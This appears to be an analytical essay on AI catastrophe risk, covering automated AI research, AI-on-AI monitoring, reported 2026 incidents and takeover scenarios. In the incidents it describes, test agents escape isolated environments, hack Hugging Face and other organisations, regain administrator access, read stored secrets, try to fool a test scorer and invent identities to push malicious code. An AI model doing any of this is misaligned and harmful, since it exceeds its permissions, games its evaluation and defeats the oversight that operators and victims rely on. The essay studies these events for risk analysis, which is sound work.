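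Doubling the pace of progress is also far less than employees' own reports suggest. Those using Anthropic's best internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They may have overestimated, but Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, shows how both figures could be right:

**Overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of work not sped up + share sped up ÷ speed-up of that share)**

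If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the work overall would go about twice as fast. Even if AI did that 55% instantly, the overall speed-up would be only 2.2 times. Better models would then add little unless they could take over the remaining work, such as choosing experiments and waiting for them to run. This is a reason to expect a weak feedback loop between better models and faster AI research. However, AI has been taking over new kinds of work quickly, and METR saw no major bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

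Even if the pace of AI research only doubled and then stayed constant, the faster pace would matter for flaws passed from one generation of models to the next. METR learned of three unreleased models at Anthropic that finished training between July and October 2026. If each counted as a generation, ten generations would take about a year.

### Can people keep checking the work?

Anthropic already relies on AI to supervise AI. Its most-used internal platform had about 30,000 agents running at once in August 2026. According to Mint, an automatic monitor checked every action before it was taken and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reached a person each week.

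A few human reviewers can be enough if the automatic stages select the right cases for them. But the accuracy of those stages is uncertain, and a monitor based on the same model as the agents might share their blind spots. Anthropic's automatic code reviewer is a useful safeguard, but the company estimated that it would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

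Anthropic also found that human review had become a bottleneck as Claude wrote more code. A laboratory can respond by slowing down, hiring more reviewers or letting more work through without a person reading it, and competition pushes it towards the last option. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that companies track how much research they have automated and whether their ability to oversee it is keeping pace.

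How a company divides its computing is one rough sign of its priorities. In a sample week in July, Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research computing for safety work. Within AI-driven research, the share was about 12%. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, the company called these figures conservative because it counted research as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally.

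### Are a few laboratories the narrowest chokepoint?

A handful of companies train the most capable AI models, and many other organisations build on those models. A flaw in one laboratory's research could therefore reach customers in every function examined so far, even if those customers had never dealt with one another. This arguably makes AI laboratories the narrowest chokepoint. Chip production is just as concentrated, at ASML and TSMC, but chips do not determine the goals of the software that runs on them.

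A counterargument is that a laboratory can pass on a flaw to its customers, but each customer would still have to decide whether to give the model authority. A model with a dangerous aim can do little to a grid if the operator uses it only to forecast demand. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, has used AI mainly for advice, and few British financial firms let agents act with little human involvement. A cautious customer could also require trials, a separate backup and the right to disconnect the model.

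This reply is largely right about a catastrophe in 2026, but three things weaken it as customers come to rely on AI:

- **Customers can't inspect everything they buy.** A hospital or grid company can test a model on its own tasks, but it depends on the developer to look for hidden aims.
- **Authority can carry over to a successor.** A company may spend a year testing one model and then receive a new version from its supplier. Developers often let customers stay on an old version, but usually for a limited time.
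- **Laboratories are their own customers.** They can give research agents access to code, computing power and training data without any outsider's approval. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside leading AI companies plausibly had the means and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without people's knowledge. The intrusions by AI agents earlier in 2026 make that less hypothetical.

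The laboratory therefore gains power over other functions whenever a customer delegates more, but customers that keep a working fallback limit that power.

### Applying the three questions to AI research

A pause in AI research would not directly kill anyone. Existing models would keep running, and the main loss would be any cures or safeguards the research would have produced. The pause would also give people more time to examine the latest models.

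Most of a laboratory's decisions are also reversible. If a new model is flawed, the developer can withdraw it and restore the previous one, which is far easier than replacing an electrical transformer. In the meantime, customers could lose a vital service only if they had no other way to provide it.

Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is irreversible because anyone can then copy them. Barnett writes that the weights of the leading open models take up around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train may run on only a few. Even a laboratory that never released a dangerous model might be unable to prove that it had deleted every copy. An AI with authority to publish weights could release them in the time a file takes to upload, so a person should approve that step.

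AI research is a candidate because of its leverage, the subject of the third question. A flawed research system could influence its successor, and through it a power grid, a supply chain or a clearing house. To kill a million people, the flaw would have to survive the laboratory's checks, cause harm in the function where the successor was used, and get past any safeguards people had kept there. This would require handing much less control to AI in nuclear command than on a grid.

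AI research was not a chokepoint at the depth of automation reported in late 2026, because people still set its direction and few vital functions depended on its products. But people may be losing the ability to do the work without AI. One Anthropic employee said they had last written code about five months earlier. According to Zinner, the company has warned investors that it may lose sight of parts of its own work as it uses Claude more. If that happened, staff might still have the authority to reject a successor model but no longer understand enough of how Claude had built it to know when they should.

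## Whether AI could gain control without being given it

Most of the functions examined so far become chokepoints only when people hand a great deal of authority to AI. If an AI of roughly human ability can take that authority for itself, a list of delegated functions understates the danger. Some evidence on this question comes from 2026, when AI agents broke into real computer systems several times.

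### Entering a system and running a function

Breaking into a power company's computers is much easier than running its grid. To run a function against the wishes of the people in charge, an intruder needs three things:

- access that lasts, since a stoppage usually takes days or weeks to kill many people
- knowledge of the process, such as which switch feeds which town
- operators who don't notice, or who can't switch to manual control

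Human hackers have sometimes gained partial control of systems without being given it. In December 2015, attackers whom the US government later linked to the Russian military cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. They had been inside the power companies' networks for at least six months and had learned how to operate the circuit breakers. But the companies' crews went to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within about six hours.

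Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged roughly 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant over several months while operators saw normal readings. Its makers understood the plant's machinery in detail and had the resources of at least one state.

An irreversible act requires less of an intruder, because the intruder does not need to keep its access afterwards. For example, it would need to send only one valid launch order.

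### The intrusions of 2026

In July 2026, agents based on OpenAI's models were taking cybersecurity tests in an environment that OpenAI had meant to cut off from the internet. OpenAI reported that the agents got online on 8 July and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories.

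In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' records on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another were exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

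According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the intrusion with help from its own AI tools, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The company found no evidence that the agents had altered the public models or software it distributes. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents were inside its infrastructure for about two and a half days. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, but Wijk and colleagues found that the attack had already weakened by the morning of the 12th, partly because many of the agents' test runs had ended.

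The same agents also got into OpenAI's own research systems. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service that supplies software packages. They took the service offline, and the tests resumed two days later. On 19 July, agents based on a different model regained administrator control using material that earlier agents had left behind.

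According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents could also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI did not link the Hugging Face attack to its agents until 20 July. Its responders then removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. On 25 July the company stopped all use and training of the main model involved, and on 29 July it shut down another version from the same family, which it had since found.

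OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own past test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models entered the systems of three organisations during six of those runs, the earliest in April. Testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open.

Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data and continued after recognising that the company was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was online for about an hour and ran on 15 systems. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model entered a third company's application and stopped by itself once it concluded that the target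 was real. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had not noticed anything.

Another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics on 19 June while researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents a minister tabled in November, the agent read non-public files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence it had seen patient records or set up continuing access. The deputy prime minister said the portal was separate from the system that runs Medicare, which was unaffected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

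OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August but did not email the agency responsible until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The agency's staff first saw the email about a day and a half after OpenAI sent it, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach after nine days. At a parliamentary hearing, an OpenAI executive agreed that the breach might never have become known without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

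The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave its own agents internet access during a cybersecurity test. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and, by implication, 9 of the 10 runs, about a fifth of its 43 runs.

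In the most serious case, the agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to win the maintainer's approval, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, and AISI stopped every run within about an hour of the alert. It found no real-world harm, but wrote that several attempts had nearly succeeded and that human vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, had stopped them.

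### How close the agents came to running anything

| System | Did access last? | Did the agents know how to run it? | Could people stop them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | About two and a half days | They explored it but showed no sign of trying to run it | Yes, once they noticed |
| OpenAI's internal software service | On and off for more than three weeks | Partly; they used it for their own purposes | Yes, but the first attempt did not last |
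| The three organisations | Not beyond individual test runs, as far as Anthropic reported | No sign of it | Two had not noticed |
| Medicare statistics portal | No | No sign of it | Nobody noticed |
| Targets of AISI's agents | The most serious attempts failed | No sign of it | Yes, within about an hour of the alert |

Of these cases, the one at OpenAI came closest to an AI running something without permission. The agents had administrator control of an internal software service at least twice, used it to exchange messages, and generated so much activity that it stopped working on 4 July. Staff saw some of the warning signs but misjudged them. However, OpenAI's engineers could take the service offline without endangering anyone, which a power company could not do with its grid.

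None of the systems in the table controls physical equipment that keeps people alive, so the 2026 cases fall well short of the control of physical systems that RAND's team considered necessary for extinction. They also show little about whether an agent could keep a complicated process going, since none of the agents had any reason to try.

The agents also depended on computers that other people owned. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that an uncontrolled AI operating worldwide would need data centres, networks, electricity, factories and robots. OpenAI could stop its agents because they ran on its machines, and Anthropic reported that Claude had not copied itself elsewhere in any of its three incidents. Gruetzemacher counts an event as a loss of control only if regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, so the 2026 intrusions would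 probably not qualify.

### Two ways to read the evidence

On one reading, these events show that an AI can gain authority that nobody gave it. OpenAI's agents were not superintelligent, yet they escaped their test environment and then broke into a company with professional defences. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot".

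Meta said its models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. By the time of the Australian hearing, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of security incidents involving its agents. METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

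The other reading is that stolen access tends to be temporary, while granted authority lasts. An intruder has to hide from the staff, but if a grid company put an AI in charge of its control room, the staff would explain the process to it, renew its access and repair it when it failed. Its mistakes could also pass for normal operation. Hugging Face treated the agents' activity as an attack and expelled them within days, whereas some errors in ERCOT's dispatch data could go unnoticed for months.

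The 2026 cases better support this second reading, but "found and cut off" describes them too generously. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, but Services Australia and at least two of the three organisations that Anthropic's agents entered learned of theirs from the developer. Several intrusions ended because a test run ended, not because anyone cut off the agent. The developers could find them afterwards because they had kept records of what their agents did. Someone running a copy of a model on their own computers might keep no records and would have less reason to report an intrusion.

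The known cases also leave out any intrusions that nobody has found. Human hackers have stayed hidden for far longer than any of these agents. US agencies said in February 2024 that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, had kept access to the networks of some American infrastructure organisations for at least five years. Stolen access can therefore last, though the group had not used it to run anything.

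The agents were trying to pass tests or answer questions, so their failure to stay hidden or take over a service is weak evidence of what an agent seeking lasting control could do. They also ran without some of the safeguards on released models. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked what its models did, and OpenAI says its production guardrails would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. Outsiders have only the companies' statements as evidence for this. Safeguards on released models also do not protect anyone from an agent that a laboratory is still testing.

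### What would settle the question

The first reading would gain support if an agent kept hidden access to an infrastructure operator's systems for months, gave commands to the operator's equipment, or got back in after being removed. OpenAI's agents have got back in after being removed, but in a research environment. A model that kept running on computers its developer could not reach would be even stronger evidence, because the developer could no longer simply shut it down.

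The second reading would gain support if victims began to find intrusions sooner and on their own. Infrastructure companies could test it directly by giving an agent access to a realistic copy of a control system and seeing whether their staff notice and take manual control. The accounts of the 2026 intrusions don't describe such a test.

The two routes to control are connected, because delegating control to AI makes seizing it more rewarding. An intruder in a control room run by people has to learn the process and keep the operators from intervening. If people have handed the same control room to AI and kept no fallback, an intruder that takes over the AI gains its knowledge of the process, and no one can switch to manual control.

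Even an AI that only advises can give an intruder some influence. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack on a grid company whose operators consult an AI assistant. Without touching the grid's controls, the attacker corrupts one of the assistant's sources. The assistant then recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, and an operator short of time accepts it. Thapa and colleagues recommend narrow permissions, human approval and ways to undo an action, which would limit the damage whether the fault came from the AI or an intruder.

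Removing an AI that has stolen control can also be dangerous. Gruetzemacher warns that, in an extreme case, containing a hostile AI could mean shutting down networks or power supplies, and that officials might hesitate if they expected many deaths. He therefore recommends protecting food, medicine and electricity supplies in advance, and fitting energy systems with physical shutdown controls that only people can operate. A country with long buffer times could withstand disconnecting an AI, whether it had stolen control or people had put it in charge.

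## Whether delegation must be broad or only deep in a few places

People can disconnect a faulty AI only if they can manage without it. A country that had handed over two or three functions could prepare to run them without AI. But several well-known accounts of AI catastrophe describe a world in which AI does nearly all the work and people can no longer take that work back. If those accounts are right, the breadth of delegation matters more than its depth in any one function.

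### Catastrophes that need AI almost everywhere

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes a future with "reasonably broad deployment of AI". In its first part, institutions use AI to pursue goals that are easy to measure. A police force that wants fewer reported crimes, for example, could prevent crime or discourage people from reporting it. At first people correct such problems by choosing better measures. Eventually the corrections become too complicated for human reasoning, so people hand them to AI too, and that AI also pursues something measurable.

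In the second part, training produces some systems that seek influence, because behaving well is a good way to gain more of it. These systems stay useful until people reach the point where they "could not recover from a correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems break down together. Christiano expects such a failure to happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems malfunction and push others into conditions far from their training, where they malfunction too.

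The story needs broad delegation because people who could still run the police, hospitals and power stations would recover. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI "employees". By then, he said, people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI could stop them from trying. He did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, and he wrote that any precise scenario is bound to be unlikely. He also thought that if people fix small failures well, they may never get a medium-sized one that warns them.

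Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, described a similar ending without a sudden betrayal. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), companies adopt software that can manage staff, and those that refuse fall behind. Mostly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to trade with one another and with factories whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Courts look for harm to consumers and find none, because the web's goods are so cheap. By the time people agree that the companies are working against them, those companies supply their basic needs. The web then gradually uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

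Critch tells three versions of the story. In one, software replaces engineers before managers, and in another, banks automate themselves instead of losing their business to digital currencies. All three end the same way because competition drives them, so correcting one company's AI would only let a rival take its place. In the version with automated banks, governments could shut down the web only by fighting a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

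The production web has to be almost complete to be dangerous in this way. If people still ran the power stations or the mines, they could stop the factories by withholding electricity or ore. The story also depends on governments never coordinating well enough to keep part of the chain under human control, since any country with strict rules loses business to a country with looser ones.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains more fully why people would lose their say. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people to function. Consumers account for around 70% of spending in the American economy, and workers have received about 60% of its income for over a century. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. The table lists what people can do while institutions still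 need them.

| What people contribute | What it lets them do | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Earn money to spend, and strike | AI that does nearly every job more cheaply |
| Taxes | Demand services and a vote in return | Governments that live on taxes from AI companies |
| Military and police service | Refuse orders, or let a government fall | Automated weapons and surveillance |
| Work in courts and government offices | Use discretion in applying the rules | AI that drafts, interprets and enforces the law |
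| Passing on ideas and customs | Drop the ones that harm them | AI that creates and spreads culture without people |

The power to refuse orders has mattered in practice. In August 1991, KGB commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days.

If AI takes over only one function in the table, people still have the others. Earlier machines replaced weavers or clerks, who could move to other work and keep earning wages and paying taxes. Kulveit and colleagues worry about AI that competes across nearly all mental work at once. They also doubt that one institution could rescue the others. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on it for their living, but it would no longer depend on them for revenue.

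This process could happen without misalignment, even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked. A reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts the argument about culture, which is that customs had to keep people productive, and therefore alive, and that this constraint would vanish once AI made human labour obsolete.

The closest historical test is countries that live on oil, which Kulveit and colleagues cite as a warning, but the evidence is mixed. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over much longer periods, found in 2011 that growing reliance on oil did not make them more authoritarian. Kuwait takes very little tax from its citizens and still gives them free schooling and health care. So a population can lose bargaining power without losing its livelihood, at least while its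 rulers are human. Being needed also gives any particular group only weak protection, as the Bengal famine showed.

### Catastrophes that could start in one place

Other writers expect that a failure in a few important places could be enough. Stix and colleagues, for instance, warn that a malfunction in critical infrastructure, the military or AI research could cascade into connected systems. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper about national security, describe three routes to lost control:

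- **Erosion.** Companies and armies come to rely on AI through many small, sensible decisions. Eventually, switching it off would cut off people's livelihoods.
- **An unleashed agent.** One person releases a capable AI without safeguards. It copies itself to other data centres, steals money, hacks robots and uses them to spread biological weapons.
- **Automated research.** One laboratory runs, say, 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person. If this made progress only ten times faster overall, the laboratory would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

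Erosion needs broad delegation. One reckless person could unleash the agent, but its plan also relies on many other people having already bought robots that can do careful physical work and connected them to networks. Hendrycks and colleagues call today's humanoid robots rudimentary.

Automated research could happen inside one building, although the danger would then be superintelligence rather than delegation. Christiano wrote that the faster AI improves, the less likely it is to be deployed broadly, and that without broad deployment the same basic problems would arise within a single laboratory.

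AI laboratories already have to choose how deeply to delegate their safety work. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk at METR, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind plan to use AI more and more in that work. She said staff can either check everything, which slows the company down, or stop checking and "hand the AIs the power to take over".

Experts can study each delegation more closely if there are only a few deep ones. In the recorded talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano agreed with an audience member that people have a better chance of understanding AI systems if there are fewer of them and more human work goes into each, but he thought some risk would remain. A hundred specialists could spend a year examining one AI in a grid control room, which is impossible for the AI systems in a hundred thousand ordinary firms. But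 a mistake in the control room would harm far more people than one in a typical firm.

### How a failure spreads from a hub

A function deeply delegated to AI can affect places that have never used AI. How far the harm spreads depends on how many other functions rely on that function.

Daron Acemoglu and three colleagues showed in *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (2012) that trouble in a single industry can move a whole economy when a few industries supply many others. Economists had expected such troubles to mostly cancel out in a large economy, since some industries have a good year while others have a bad one. In an invented economy of 100 equally important and independent industries, each with random ups and downs of about 10% a year, total output varies by only about 1%. If one industry is instead a hub, such as electricity, and a 10% fall in its output cuts total output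 by 5%, that hub alone makes the economy vary by about 5%, even if the other 99 are steady.

If industries were equal and independent, an economy with 100 times as many of them would be ten times steadier. Acemoglu and his colleagues also used the links between suppliers and customers in the United States to estimate the effect for the real American economy, and found that it would be at most about twice as steady.

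Their model covers ordinary ups and downs in output and assumes that firms can partly replace a missing input with something else, which is reasonable for steel but much less so for electricity during a blackout. David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi found in 2019 that accounting for hard-to-replace inputs roughly tripled the estimated effect of the 1970s oil shocks on world output. Neither study estimates deaths, so they support the claim that hubs exist but don't show that any hub is a chokepoint.

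In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2010), Sergey Buldyrev and his colleagues modelled a power network and a communications network in which each power station depends on one communications node for control, and that node depends on the station. Removing some stations disables their partner nodes, which splits the communications network into pieces. Nodes cut off from the main piece fail, as do the stations paired with them, and failures continue to spread back and forth between the two networks.

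A single random network with four links per node keeps a large connected core until about 75% of its nodes have failed. Two such networks that depend on each other collapse when about 39% of the nodes in one of them fail. At that point the share of nodes still working drops abruptly from almost a third to zero, so operators who saw only moderate damage could be very close to losing everything.

Buldyrev and his colleagues used the Italian blackout of September 2003 as their example. The official inquiry traced its start to a power line in Switzerland that discharged into a tree, so the blackout illustrates the model more than it confirms it. The model is also pessimistic, because it makes every node depend on a partner and gives it no backup. Some of the same researchers later showed that the networks fail gradually if enough nodes can work without a partner.

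AI could add connections of the kind the model describes. If a control room relies on an AI in a distant data centre, the grid and the data centre depend on each other. A battery or diesel generator can keep the data centre running for a while if the grid fails, but the control room is safe only if it can also run without the AI.

### Shared faults

Functions with no direct connection can also fail together if they depend on the same product. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Microsoft Windows. Its software had access to the most protected part of the operating system, so the error crashed the whole machine. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers were affected, less than 1% of all Windows computers, but they included machines at airlines, hospitals, banks, broadcasters and emergency call centres around the world.

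CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then the damaged computers could not start properly, so staff had to repair many of them one at a time. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Hospitals went back to paper and postponed some treatment. The failure cost billions of dollars, but nobody has linked it to large-scale deaths, partly because staff still knew how to work without the machines.

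On 20 October 2025, an error at Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider, affected services including Snapchat and British banks. Two automatic programs in Amazon's Virginia data centres had interfered with each other and erased the address that other software used to find a major database. The automation could not repair the error, so engineers did it by hand within about three hours. Amazon's system for starting new servers depended on that database and had built up a backlog, so full recovery took about 15 hours.

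Neither case involved modern AI, but both show how customers who make separate decisions can end up sharing one weak point. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a country has six vital functions, and each has a 2% chance of failing in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance that three or more fail in the same year is:

**20 × 0.02³ × 0.98³ ≈ 0.015%**

There are 20 ways to choose three functions out of six, and the chance of four or more failing adds almost nothing. A triple failure would happen about once in 6,500 years. Now suppose all six functions use the same AI model, which has a 0.5% chance each year of a fault that stops them all. The chance of three or more failures becomes:

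**0.5% + 99.5% × 0.015% ≈ 0.515%**

That is about once in 194 years, or 34 times as often. An inspector checking one function at a time would hardly notice, because each function's own risk of failure rises only from 2% to about 2.5%.

| Change to the six functions | Chance of three or more failing in a year |
|---|---|
| No shared fault | 0.015% |
| A 0.5% shared fault | 0.515% |
| The same shared fault, with every function otherwise twice as reliable | 0.502% |
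| A 0.25% shared fault | 0.265% |

Making each function twice as reliable by itself barely reduces the chance of a joint failure, while halving the chance of the shared fault roughly halves it. A regulator trying to prevent joint failures would therefore do better to require companies to use different suppliers or install updates in stages than to improve each company separately.

Safeguards can share faults too. A common strategy for protecting people from AI is to use several layers of safety measures, so that some can fail without disaster. Dung and Mai, researchers at German universities, point out that its success depends on how much the layers tend to fail together.

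The invented example leaves out how long the failures last, which largely determines how many people die. The CrowdStrike and Amazon failures ended within days because engineers could find and fix the fault. A misaligned model might give bad orders that looked normal, and customers with no fallback would have to keep using it while engineers investigated. A shared fault could be catastrophic only if people had delegated several functions deeply to the same model, because an AI that only advises can't stop a function by crashing.

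### What an AI would need after it took control

The arguments for depth and breadth may concern different outcomes. One hypothesis is that deep delegation in one place can be enough to cause mass death, but a permanent loss of control requires broad delegation, because an AI must keep itself supplied with power, chips and repairs.

For a few functions, delegation can allow a catastrophe even if it is deep in only a small number of places. Nuclear command is the clearest example. Electricity is a weaker one, because a national blackout would involve many control rooms.

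The second half depends on how much AI needs people. In 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. Software handled nearly all of them by restarting the job, but people still had to replace the broken parts. Data centres typically store only enough diesel for one to a few days, and their chips wear out within years. An AI that threatened people would therefore also have a buffer time, and its buffer for electricity could be shorter than theirs.

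Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, counts AI as self-sufficient, and so no longer dependent on people, if AI systems could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely after every person suddenly died. They would need robots to maintain power stations, mine quartz, make chips and build data centres, and they would have to solve unforeseen problems. Cotra treats self-sufficiency as a condition for AI to kill everyone and survive, since AI systems that killed everyone without it would be "taking themselves down with us". She thinks AI could become self-sufficient within five years and is more likely than not to do so within ten.

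Self-sufficiency depends on delegation as well as ability. AI might be able to run power stations with robots, but it would not be self-sufficient if people still did that work. Cotra considers this a useful feature of her definition, because she expects companies to automate the whole chain of AI production as soon as they can.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance that AI will no longer need humans within 20 years at less than 10%. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an edited conversation with Cotra, he gives a median forecast of 50 years and a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. He has written about pavement delivery robots that seemed ready to spread everywhere six years earlier and still have not. A robot whose elbow motor fails after a week is useless to a business, however good its software. Lee also doubts that AI could quickly learn what experienced chip workers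 know about particular machines but have never written down.

Cotra replied that companies would train AI on this knowledge because it is valuable, and that better AI could also learn by trial and error. She thinks poor robot "brains" are a bigger obstacle than poor robot bodies. Neither forecast rests on a checkable model, but Lee's cases describe what happened to real machines in the physical world, and Cotra's argument depends on the fastest change happening there.

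Cotra and Lee agree more closely about an intermediate stage. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions of people, and she wants researchers to map the whole chain and track how that number changes. If it fell to thousands or hundreds, an AI could perhaps get by with a few coerced or willing helpers. Lee thinks this would take far more people, but he accepts that AI might run a whole society through workers with cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could do everything.

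This weakens the claim that permanent control requires broad delegation, because an AI might need to run only the functions that make people obey. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948 while depending on its people for almost everything. It has also depended on soldiers and police who could have turned against it, and an automated force would remove that check. In another post, Cotra describes a stage well past self-sufficiency when every country relies entirely on an automated military and AI could easily take over if it tried.

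An AI ruling one country by force would still need chips, so it would have to control or bargain with the few other countries that make them and the machines that print them. Its workers could also sabotage equipment or hide broken parts, which is harder to prevent than open rebellion. Coercion could therefore keep an AI in power for a long time, but whether it could do so permanently is much less clear.

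The one exception to the need for breadth is a disaster that destroys the AI as well but still permanently ends humanity's ability to steer its future. A nuclear war or an engineered epidemic might leave survivors who never rebuilt, and an AI pursuing the wrong aim could cause such a disaster without planning for its own survival. The disaster would have to be far worse than one that killed a million people.

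So the hypothesis holds up reasonably well for AI that has to stay in control of people who resist it. How broad the delegation must be depends on how many people AI production needs, which nobody has measured.

### Will people hand over so much?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish what an AI can do from its power to change its surroundings. Contrary to an assumption behind most of these scenarios, they argue that people can limit this power even as AI's abilities grow. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as earlier technologies did. Factories took about forty years to reorganise around electric motors after the first power stations opened.

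Narayanan and Kapoor think the most dangerous uses will spread slowest. They cite a tool that many American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it. Failures like this make institutions cautious. An AI that took instructions too literally would also fail at small tasks before anyone trusted it with large ones. They expect human jobs to consist increasingly of checking and controlling AI, and they recommend familiar protections such as narrow permissions, audits and automatic shut-offs.

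Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to wear down such caution, since a company that checks every decision will be slower than one that doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that this depends on the industry. The self-driving car company Waymo moved carefully and expanded. Its rival Cruise lost its California permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and Cruise's owner later closed the robotaxi business. Regulators and customers could see that accident, but a company that let AI set its prices or manage its suppliers with little oversight might gain an advantage for years before anyone noticed a problem.

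Christiano gives a different reply in his essay, which is that an influence-seeking system would behave well in small trials to gain more authority. A good record would therefore be weak evidence of how it would act once people could no longer correct it. Testing would still catch systems that were merely faulty, which are the only kind known to have caused serious harm so far.

Their argument is also weaker inside the AI industry. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical obstacles would delay automation there by more than a couple of years once the technology was ready, because the industry is lightly regulated and eager to use its own products. By Anthropic's own measure, the share of its research done by its AI has already grown far faster than factories' use of electric motors did.

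Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest against the broad scenarios, in which thousands of institutions would have to give up control. Electricity and finance have so far followed their pattern, with most AI limited to advice or narrow tasks. Their argument is less reassuring about a few deep delegations, since one laboratory or government can make those without waiting for the rest of the economy. They also exclude military AI from their analysis because of its secrecy and unusual pressures, so their argument does not cover nuclear command.
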